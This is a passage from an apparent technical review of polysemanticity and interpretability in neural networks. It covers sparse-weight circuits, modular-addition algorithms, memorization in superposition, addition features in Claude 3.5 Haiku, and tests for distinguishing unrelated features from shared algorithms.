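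The second step uses an attention head, the component that lets a transformer copy information from earlier tokens. At each earlier token, the head computes a key, which determines how much attention the token gets, and a value, which is the information to copy. The quote detector supplies the key, and the quote type neuron supplies the value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type, which determines the closing quote.

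Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 5 and nine later tokens have a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the quote gets $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or 94 percent of the attention. If the quote's type is encoded as +1 or −1 and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94. Without the detector, the head would spread its attention evenly and output +0.1 or −0.1, and the signal would weaken as the string got longer.

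The two neurons carry roughly the sum and the difference of the original channels, a 45-degree rotation. Both neurons are polysemantic if the features are taken to be "single quote" and "double quote". But the attention head uses the quote's position and its type separately, and each neuron supplies one of these, so the head never has to undo the rotation. In this circuit, the detector has one purpose, and "a string opens here" describes it better than a list of two quotes.

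That conclusion applies only to this task. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 might also help with strings or do something unrelated.

Gao and colleagues also examined some nodes across all the training data, not just on the task. The node that carries the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it is unusually clean.

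A shortage of weights may also favour a shared algorithm, such as the detector, while discouraging unrelated features from sharing a neuron. Without the detector, a later component could find any quote by reading both original channels, which takes two weights. The detector needs two weights to read those channels and one to write its result, and each component that uses it then needs only one. Ten such components would therefore need 20 weights without the detector and 13 with it, including the detector's own three.

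For this attention head alone, though, reading the original channels directly would take fewer edges. Other parts of the model may also use the detector, its activation function may help, or training may not have found the solution with fewer edges.

Another sparse code model divides the same information differently, with one neuron that responds to double quotes and another that responds to single quotes (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*). Both arrangements are sensible, so the task alone does not determine which features the neurons should represent.

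### What the neurons still share

Gao and colleagues found that the models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also do other work, especially in harder tasks, though much less than dense models do. They suggest that a small amount of superposition among a few nodes may be useful even when weights are scarce, or that the models may still be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while large sparse autoencoders have millions of units.

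The improvement with width fits the second explanation, but also a mixture of the two. Only much wider models could show whether the sharing eventually stops. The researchers usually let each neuron keep at least four nonzero weights during training to stop neurons from becoming useless, but they suspect that this also keeps some irrelevant neurons alive and makes randomly chosen nodes look less monosemantic.

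A dense model needs few active neurons at a time to keep its features separate. With sparse weights, Gao and colleagues could allow more neurons to be active before the features became polysemantic, so sparse weights and sparse activity can partly substitute for each other. Some limit on activity still helped, but a very strict one worsened the trade-off between prediction and circuit size.

The researchers also measured simplicity by replacing each node's activity with one of two values and checking whether the circuit still worked. This generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, the opposite of the result for circuit size, although the results were noisy. Two values may not be enough for a circuit that counts nested brackets. One of its channels is weak outside a list, stronger inside a list, and strongest inside a list within a list. The channel represents only one feature,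 but its strength matters. Models with fewer nonzero weights may rely more on such differences in strength.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short Python rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75 percent of the weight's effect and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that worked reliably on ten samples of new text.

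| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Individual weights tend to have larger effects in sparse models, which makes them easier to explain, but even among weights with similar effects, those in the sparse models were easier to explain.

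Most weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Failing does not show that a weight has several functions, because the rules could use only nearby tokens. One weight in a string-closing circuit scored −0.98, where the maximum is normally 1, when its rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when the rule could also use up to eight previous tokens. Whether a weight looks interpretable therefore depends partly on what kinds of description the researchers allow.

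The weights can also reveal structure that is not visible in a neuron's activity. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sorted its 20 strongest inputs into five groups. Some raise its activity for speech verbs, while others lower it for verbs such as "thought" and "believed" or respond to punctuation.

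The five groups of inputs, which they call parallel roles, do not necessarily give the neuron five functions. A neuron may need negative weights from similar verbs to detect speech verbs well, just as a dog detector might need negative weights from wolves. Counting the neuron's functions would also require knowing how later layers use it.

### Whether the circuits are really in the model

Much of the evidence for simple circuits depends on the search that finds them, and Drori showed that this search can find circuits the model does not use. In one experiment, the task was to continue a sentence with "is" if it mentioned a male name and "when" if it mentioned a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". There is no reason for a model to have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. On the sensible version of the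 task, with "he" and "she", a circuit of about ten nodes reached a similar loss.

A comment on Drori's post suggests how this can happen. Removing a node by fixing it at a constant value changes the inputs to everything after it. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find a combination of removals whose side effects happen to produce the right answer. The commenter proposes a stricter test, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove.

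Nodes can also change their function when the search removes other nodes. In one of Drori's circuits, a node had negative activity for female names, but in the full model it had positive activity for male names. A polysemantic node might therefore look monosemantic in a circuit only because the search has removed the inputs that caused its other responses.

Some circuits also failed on slightly different inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name also gives the right answer. The full model was right on 81 percent of sentences in which both names had the same gender. Many of the 77 circuits that Drori examined gave the correct pronoun almost no probability in those sentences, so they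 implemented the wrong rule.

These results apply less directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. Drori fixed removed nodes at zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their average. Drori thinks using the average might have been more faithful, although it would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

Some evidence for the original circuits also does not depend on the search. The bracket circuit measures depth by averaging a signal over all preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal, and found that the full model wrongly closes long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake.

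Drori criticises the method used to find circuits, not training with sparse weights. Sparse models may still mix features less, but we don't know whether the difference would remain 16-fold with a more faithful method.

### The cost, and cheaper alternatives

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both for training and for use. Current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but zeros scattered through a matrix break up those blocks. On the H100, a common chip, the hardware for dense blocks is about 16 times as fast as the rest. Training also computes an update for every weight, including those at zero, to determine which weights to keep.

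Gao and colleagues do not expect the most capable models to be trained this way, but they hope to train one about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still says that no one has solved the problem of keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Training a model with sparse activations may take less compute than training one with sparse weights. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) force the input to each MLP through a large set of fixed directions, few of which can be active at once. They estimate that their model with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a comparable dense one. However, its weights remain dense, so the method does not limit each neuron to a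 few connections.

Researchers can also use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activity and that of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The dense model therefore has a direction that influences the same choice. This doesn't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit, particularly since the researchers trained the two models to match.

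Making a model sparse can also change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method for making a trained model's attention sparse. The resulting attention patterns overlapped with the original ones more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces each weight matrix of a dense model with the product of two sparse matrices, which adds a set of new units between the inputs and outputs. For example, if 100 inputs connect to 100 outputs with equal weights, the matrix has 10,000 nonzero entries, but sending everything through one new unit takes only 200. Real matrices are less regular, so the sparse versions are approximations.

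After Yan and colleagues did this to all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and adjusted the remaining weights, the model's loss was 3.44. A model of the same design that they trained with sparse weights, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. Rewriting GPT-2 took less than 1 percent as much text as training the sparse model, not counting GPT-2's original training text. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained with sparse weights barely affected its performance, whereas the rewritten GPT-2 depended on its circuits.

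This was not a strong test of Gao and colleagues' method, because about a third of the comparison model's weights were nonzero and it had no limit on activity. The new units are another way to describe what GPT-2 computes, and GPT-2's own neurons remain as polysemantic as before.

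## Case 7: arithmetic, where one algorithm serves many inputs

The quote detector in Case 6 responds to two kinds of quote because both require the same step. Addition is a larger example, in which a few hundred neurons use one method for thousands of different inputs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so the numbers wrap round from 112 to 0. The network has one layer with a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons with ReLUs. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

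### Numbers as angles

The network turns each number into an angle. At frequency $k$, increasing the number by 1 adds $k/113$ of a full turn to the angle. Increasing the number by 113 therefore adds exactly $k$ full turns, which leaves the angle unchanged, so the wrapping happens automatically. The algorithm has four steps, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two inputs.

1. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of each angle, at several frequencies.
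2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle, in effect using the identities $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and $\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$.
3. For each candidate answer, with angle $\gamma$, the output weights compute $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$. This is 1 if the candidate is right and less than 1 otherwise.
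4. The network adds up each candidate's scores over all the frequencies, and the highest total wins.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### A sum worked by hand

Take 60 + 70, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 60 becomes 840/113 of a turn. That is seven full turns and 49/113 of another, or 156 degrees. In the same way, 70 becomes 76/113 of a turn, or 242 degrees. The cosines of these angles are −0.91 and −0.47, and the sines are 0.41 and −0.88, so

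$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = (-0.91)(-0.47) - (0.41)(-0.88) = 0.79.$$

This is the cosine of about 38 degrees, or 12/113 of a turn. The number 17 has the same angle at this frequency, because 17 × 14 = 238 = 2 × 113 + 12.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The angle of 25 is 11/113 of a turn, so close to the target that 25 scores 0.998. The other frequencies place the candidates in different orders, so adding the scores helps separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

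| Frequency | Score of 17 | Score of 25 | Score of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

If all five frequencies have equal weight, no wrong answer does better than 33, which reaches about half of the right answer's total.

### Pairs the network never saw

After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, the network's accuracy on the other 70 percent of pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Memory alone cannot explain this, because a network that had memorised the training pairs, and also gave the same answer when the two numbers were swapped, would get only about 30 percent of the unseen pairs right.

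The algorithm is also much more compact than the table of answers. The sines and cosines of 113 numbers at five frequencies make 1,130 values, while the table has 12,769 entries. For every pair, the network scores each of the 113 candidates, which makes about 1.4 million scores in all. Nanda and colleagues approximated these scores using the formula in step 3 with one coefficient per frequency, and this explained 95 percent of their variance.

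Ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network significantly worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70 percent. Four networks with different random starts learned the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones, so the choice of frequencies seems to depend on the random start.

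The network had enough neurons and weights (roughly 226,000 weights) to memorise the training pairs, and it did so within about 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the trigonometric circuit, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when the network began to discard what it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, because the algorithm gives the same answers with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, their networks never generalised. Pressure to keep weights small can therefore favour a shared algorithm even when the network has enough capacity to memorise the training pairs.

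### How the neurons add angles

Later work has revised the second step. Nanda and colleagues described the neurons as multiplying sines and cosines, with some of the multiplication done in the attention heads. Other researchers then reported that some networks use a different algorithm, which they named "pizza" to distinguish it from the original "clock". A clock network adds the two angles before the MLP, whereas a pizza network adds the two points on the circle as vectors.

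Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and found that the supposed clock and pizza networks had nearly identical representations, both of the pizza kind. The researchers conclude that the clock version is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

In this revised account, a neuron simply receives the sum of two waves, one for each number. Both usually have about the same phase $\phi$, which is a fixed shift in the angle, so the neuron's input is

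$$\cos(\alpha+\phi)+\cos(\beta+\phi) = 2\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}+\phi\right).$$

This contains only half of the total angle, and the activation function has to double it. The algebra is simplest for neurons that square their input, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, use in their theory. The square is

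$$2\cos^2\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\bigl[1+\cos(\alpha+\beta+2\phi)\bigr].$$

He and colleagues also trained networks with ReLUs and found that each neuron's output weights follow a wave with twice the phase of its input weights, $\cos(\gamma+2\phi)$. If we multiply the square by this wave and average over neurons with evenly spread phases, every term that still contains $\phi$ cancels, leaving

$$\cos^2\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

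The second factor is the score from step 3. Each neuron's contribution is noisy, but the noise cancels across the group. With squaring neurons, three per frequency are enough if their phases are 120 degrees apart. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for ReLU neurons with random phases: the probability that they give the right answer approaches 1 as their number grows.

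The first factor was not part of the original account. It weakens the signal when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. In the worked example, it is 0.53 at frequency 14 and 0.10 at frequency 52. The right answer still has the highest score at every frequency, but by a smaller margin. Using several frequencies also helps here, because two numbers that are almost opposite at one frequency are usually closer at another.

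He and colleagues also explain why each neuron ends up with one frequency. At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts strongest and with the best-aligned phases grows fastest and crowds out the rest. This resembles the competition in Case 2, where a feature usually kept the neuron to which it had the largest starting weight.

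### Why a neuron's strongest inputs look arbitrary

Suppose a neuron has frequency 42 and a phase of zero. The value of the first number that activates it most is 0, followed by three ties, in order: 35 and 78, 70 and 43, and 105 and 8. Its strongest input pairs include 35 + 35 and 78 + 78, whose answers are 70 and 43. Someone who collected these examples without knowing the frequency would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

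The list makes sense if we count in steps of 35. At frequency 42, a step of 35 adds 1,470/113 of a turn, which is 13 full turns and 1/113 of another. The numbers 0, 35, 70 and 105 are therefore neighbours on this neuron's circle, and 78, 43 and 8 follow from 0 in the other direction. When the numbers are plotted in this order, the neuron's inputs from them form a single smooth wave.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reordered the inputs of many neurons this way, and neurons from different kinds of network then looked alike. Of the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network, 433 each had more than 85 percent of their variance explained by a single frequency. Replacing the activity of those 433 with the fitted single-frequency formulas did not change the network's accuracy. The remaining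 79 may be more mixed.

In a single layer, a neuron could not have been specific to one answer anyway, because of how it adds its inputs. If its input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, then the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A neuron that is active for both ways of making 5 must therefore also be active for at least one of the other two sums. A bias adds equally to all four inputs, so it doesn't change this.

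McCracken and colleagues compare the whole method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Frequencies narrow down the answer in a similar but approximate way. Each frequency gives a high rank to a different set of candidates, and only the right answer ranks highly in all of them.

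This explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that with random frequencies, four for 113 numbers or 12 for a million give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of its own score. In their trained networks too, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. However, networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding tend to use every possible frequency, as He and colleagues' network did.

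How interpretable a network looks can depend on which features the observer chooses, as in multiplication modulo a prime. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on this task seemed to use all frequencies at once, and took this as a sign of a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong ordering of the numbers. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and read off the fifth entry, which is 5. When the numbers are in an order like this, the neurons again fall into groups with one frequency each, and the network can be seen to multiply numbers by adding their positions.

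### Storing examples in superposition

Units in a network that memorises may also respond to many inputs, but no rule connects those inputs. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They used the autoencoder from Case 1 but trained it on finite datasets of different sizes, whereas the earlier experiments had used unlimited data. The inputs had 10,000 features, each present in one example in 1,000, and the hidden layer had two dimensions. The researchers scaled every example to length 1 and trained four networks for each dataset size.

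With few examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden activity for the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had put whole examples in superposition, which is efficient because only one example is present at a time.

With more examples, the angle between neighbouring corners shrinks, so the corners must be farther from the centre for a bias to remove the interference between them. If no two examples share a feature, the squared distance from the centre to each corner must be at least $1/(1-\cos(360°/T))$, where $T$ is the number of examples. This minimum is about 1.4 for five examples and 46 for 30. Henighan and colleagues found that the hidden vectors were longest at around 30 examples.

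With about 5,000 or more examples, the network represented features instead. It arranged five of them in a pentagon and barely represented the other 9,995. Between roughly 700 and 5,000 examples, neither pattern was clear, and the loss on new examples rose before falling again. This is double descent, in which more data can temporarily make a network worse.

The change in what the network stored was much clearer than the change in its performance. Even at the peak, the loss on new examples was only about 1.01, and a network that always outputs zeros would have a loss of 1. The networks that had learned features could not do much better than 1, because five features account for very little of an input with 10,000 features.

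Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers behind the networks with negative starting biases in Case 2, found the same three stages in a replication. There, the network learned features only at 20,000 examples, and the loss in between was as high as 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could explain the differences. Jermyn also found that changing how often features occurred in the data moved the point at which networks learned them, but changing the weight decay did not. Networks learned features once each had occurred about ten times in the training set, at least with two hidden dimensions.

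This may help explain why the network can learn addition from 30 percent of the table. Each pair appears only once, but each number appears in about 68 training pairs. The comparison is loose, though, because the autoencoder only has to recognise features, while the addition network has to learn a rule for combining them.

Memorised examples and features can also coexist in one network. Jermyn found that when one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, the network represented it at one corner of the pentagon, in place of a feature. A unit in such a network could respond partly to a general feature and partly to one memorised example.

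### An addition feature in citations and tables

Language models have to add in far more varied situations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated its MLP layers with a type of transcoder (Case 5) that has 30 million units, so their results are about these learned units, which they call features, and not about the model's neurons.

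To add 36 and 59, the model uses at least two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95. The second path looks like an entry in a memorised table, but the table only needs to cover pairs of digits and works for numbers of any length, so a small amount of memorisation can be part of a general algorithm.

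According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, language models place numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add them with a form of the clock algorithm. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a circle that repeats every ten numbers would represent the last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts with no explicit sum.

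| Text | The implicit sum |
|---|---|
| Table of astronomical measurements | A period starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, so it ends at minute 45 |
| Table of monthly costs | The cost was $26,880 and rises by about $9,000, to $35,820 |
| Citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 |

These texts are as unrelated in topic as the two passages about "John" at the beginning, but in each one the model can predict the next digits by adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

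The researchers tested this on the citation. They replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that exact change. Suppressing the feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it changed the prediction through later features that represent the sum.

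The evidence for the two tables is weaker because it consists only of the feature's activity and a plausible sum. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. They do not know how the model detects that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. Even a feature with one function may draw on many neurons, each of which could also have unrelated functions.

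A shared step can also have different consequences in different contexts. In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9, as they would in a simple sum. Other features detect that the expression continues, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate result in computing 27.

### Model size and reuse

There is little evidence on whether large models reuse algorithms more than small ones. Lindsey and colleagues measured how many features were active for both a paragraph and its translation, using English, French and Chinese. The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the other two languages. This suggests that larger models share more features across languages, but the study compared only two models, and a feature that is active in two languages may not have the same effect in both.

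Studies of shared components can be misleading if the components are large. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the parts of five language models that matter for each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. When they treated each attention head and each whole MLP block as one part, most parts mattered for several tasks. Ablating the parts that mattered for one task damaged performance on another task almost as much as ablating that other task's own parts.

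The overlap in individual neurons was mostly limited to closely related tasks, and ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons. Two tasks can therefore use the same MLP block without using the same neurons, let alone the same algorithm. Even within one task, different examples relied on mostly different neurons, and only about 4 percent of the neurons that mattered for a typical example also mattered for at least half of the others. All the models had 2 to 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether reuse changes with model size.

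Attention heads raise a similar problem. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73 percent of one type of head, but that a head used in several tasks often produced different outputs in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that the task can change both the information a shared head responds to and the effect of its output. Counting shared components in small and large models would therefore not be enough to compare how much computation the models reuse.

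The formulas above suggest how the small addition networks would change if they had fewer neurons. With squaring neurons, five frequencies need only 15 neurons, three for each frequency, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network had 433 neurons that each fitted a single frequency. With ReLUs, fewer neurons would make the votes noisier, and a very narrow network might have to use fewer frequencies and accept a smaller lead for the right answer. Each neuron could still have one frequency, so it would respond to as many pairs of numbers as before and be no more polysemantic.

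## How to tell unrelated features from a shared algorithm

An addition neuron that responds to both 35 + 35 and 78 + 78 does one job, while a neuron in Case 1 responds to two unrelated features. Both would probably look polysemantic from a list of the inputs that activate them most. But the seven cases differ in what was scarce and in what happened when the network got more room.

| Case | What was scarce | What was shared | Main cause | More width or weights |
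|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autoencoder | Dimensions | Dimensions, by rare features | Shortage | More width gives more features their own dimension |
| 2. Enough neurons | Nothing | Neurons, by pairs of features | Chance in the starting weights | Doubling the width halves the number of shared neurons |
| 3. Logic tasks | Neurons or connections | Neurons, by ANDs | Shortage in designed networks, often training in trained ones | More neurons with the same number of weights mainly help narrow layers |
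| 4. 100 functions | Neurons | Neurons, by functions | An extra term in the targets, later a fourth-power loss | Unknown, because features grew along with neurons |
| 5. Compression | Neurons | Neurons, by about 150 earlier ones each | Narrowing, the missing limit on activity, or both | Wider dense models score slightly better; removing weights changes little at first |
| 6. Sparse weights | Nonzero weights | A few neurons, by some concepts | Perhaps still too few neurons | More width makes circuits smaller; more nonzero weights make them larger |
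| 7. Addition | Nothing | One method, by all pairs of numbers | A shared algorithm | More neurons should reduce noise, with one frequency each as before |

Extra width reduced sharing in Case 1 and Case 2 but made no difference in the dense networks that Newgas trained for Case 3, so the effect of width is not enough to identify the cause of sharing.

### What six tests should find

The next table gives the result that each explanation predicts. Shortage and chance share a column because they differ mainly in test 3.

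| Test | Rotation | Shortage or chance | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rotate the axes | Mixing disappears | Overlap remains | Mixing may disappear, although the neuron had one job |
| 2. Present both features | Both stay readable | Interference | One correct result |
| 3. Add neurons | Neurons may stay mixed | Features separate, or share less often | Neurons keep the same job or divide it |
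| 4. Swap activity between contexts | Later results go wrong | Later results go wrong | Later steps carry on correctly |
| 5. Try unseen inputs | No single rule predicts the responses | No single rule predicts the responses | One rule predicts the responses |
| 6. Split into parts | Parts work alone | Parts work alone, with less interference | Parts feed the same later step |

### Rotating the axes

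Test 1 detects features that have enough dimensions but do not line up with the neurons, like fur and metal in the rotation example near the beginning. If the feature directions overlap, no rotation can line each feature up with its own neuron, even when the overlap arose by chance, as in Case 2.

Overlapping features are in superposition only if they can also be read back. To make this precise, Shi and colleagues require a single decoder of a specified type to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

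The test can mislead when the mixture is useful. In the multiplication example near the beginning, rotating the neurons' inputs by 45 degrees recovers $x$ and $y$. The network therefore looks as if it merely stored two features at an angle, although the method needs the sum and difference of $x$ and $y$.

In a real network, we also have to find the right rotation. Principal component analysis chooses perpendicular axes by how much the activity varies along them. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, applied it to the image model DINOv2 and scored each unit or axis by the similarity of the images that activated it most. The original units scored 36.2 and the new axes 33.0, so this rotation did not help, though another might.

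### A worked example of tests 2 and 4

The numbers in this example are invented. A neuron N has an activation of 2 when only A is present, 1 when only B is present, 3 when both are, and 0 when neither is. We can build two networks in which N behaves this way and only the later neurons differ.

In one network, A and B are unrelated features. Neuron P is 1 when A is present, and neuron Q is 1 when B is present. Both also respond to other features, which the example leaves out, so later neurons can't rely on P or Q alone. They read A and B as

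$$\mathrm{ReLU}(N+P-2) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(N+2Q-2).$$

In the other network, N carries the single variable "A or B". Later neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(N) - \mathrm{ReLU}(N-1)$, which is 1 whenever N is at least 1. Each reading should be 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Input | N | Unrelated: A | Unrelated: B | Single variable: "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
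| A only | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both (test 2) | 3 | 2, should be 1 | 3, should be 1 | 1 |
| A only, with N from a B input (test 4) | 1 | 0, should be 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only, with N from an A input (test 4) | 2 | 0 | 2, should be 1 | 1 |

In test 2, the network with unrelated features suffers interference, because B's contribution to N inflates the reading of A, and A's contribution inflates the reading of B. The network with a single variable still computes it correctly. Test 4 uses an A input but replaces N's activity with its activity from a B input. The first network then misses A completely, while the second still gives the right answer.

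Both tests have weaknesses. If the later neurons in the first network cap their readings at 1, the errors from test 2 disappear, although test 4 still makes the network miss A. Features that tend to occur together can also improve each other's readings, as "December" did for "Christmas" in Case 1. Some combinations never occur naturally. For example, no token is both an opening single quote and an opening double quote, so a bad result on such an input would be weak evidence about the quote detector in Case 6.

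Test 2 is still useful for finding out what a negative response does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe a neuron whose average input is −2. Its input reaches 3.5 to 3.9 for speech verbs such as "whispered" and falls to about −7 for "is" and "are". The activation function (GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU) turns both −2 and −7 into almost zero, so "is" on its own has hardly any effect on later neurons. It would matter only if something else in the same input were activating the neuron, so listing "is" as a second feature would be a mistake.

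Test 4 is uninformative if A and B activate the neuron equally, because the swap then changes nothing. A neuron that later layers ignore would also pass. We can rule that out by setting N to zero, which in the second network lowers the output from 1 to 0. A more convincing test is to swap in a different value and predict the new result, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the addition feature in Case 7.

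A failed swap is not conclusive either. A shared variable may be spread over several neurons, and changing only one can produce a combination that does not normally occur in the network. The transplant in Case 4 avoided this problem because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the activity of all of a feature's neurons.

### Adding neurons

If features share neurons because the network has too few, a network with more neurons should eventually give the features separate neurons. If the neurons implement a shared algorithm, a wider network may divide the work differently, for example by giving more neurons the same frequency with different phases. So to interpret test 3, we need to know how the new neurons divide the inputs. Even a division by topic is not conclusive, since one sparse model in Case 6 had a common detector for both kinds of quote and another model had a separate neuron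 for each.

Neurons in wider networks may also keep sharing features for other reasons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, argue that shared neurons can protect information when dropout switches some neurons off during training. For instance, three neurons could carry feature A, feature B and their sum, A + B. If any one is off, the other two are enough to work out both features. The third neuron responds to both features even though two neurons would be enough to store them.

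Marshall and Kirchner estimate how much capacity this protection preserves. If dropout removes a fraction $D$ of the neurons in each layer, a code without spare copies keeps a fraction $(1-D)^L$ of its capacity after $L$ layers, while an error-correcting code can keep about $1-D$. With 20 percent dropout and ten layers, the code without copies keeps about 11 percent and the error-correcting code about 80 percent. They report that a trained autoencoder did not lose information exponentially from layer to layer. Extra neurons would give such a network room for more protection, so its neurons might never divide. Training the same network without dropout would be a useful comparison.

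The cleanest version of this test varies the width but keeps the task and the number of nonzero weights fixed, because anything else that grows with the width could also affect the result. Repeating training from several random starts helps check whether the result is due to chance.

### Unseen inputs

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts responses to inputs the researcher did not use to write it. The trigonometric method in Case 7 passes this test, since it gives the right answers for pairs of numbers missing from the training data. A list of unrelated features includes no rule for predicting which other features the neuron responds to.

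But changing the inputs can also make any direction look as if it has several meanings. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text for the sentences that most activated units in an early language model. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels had characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. The researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit across the four collections.

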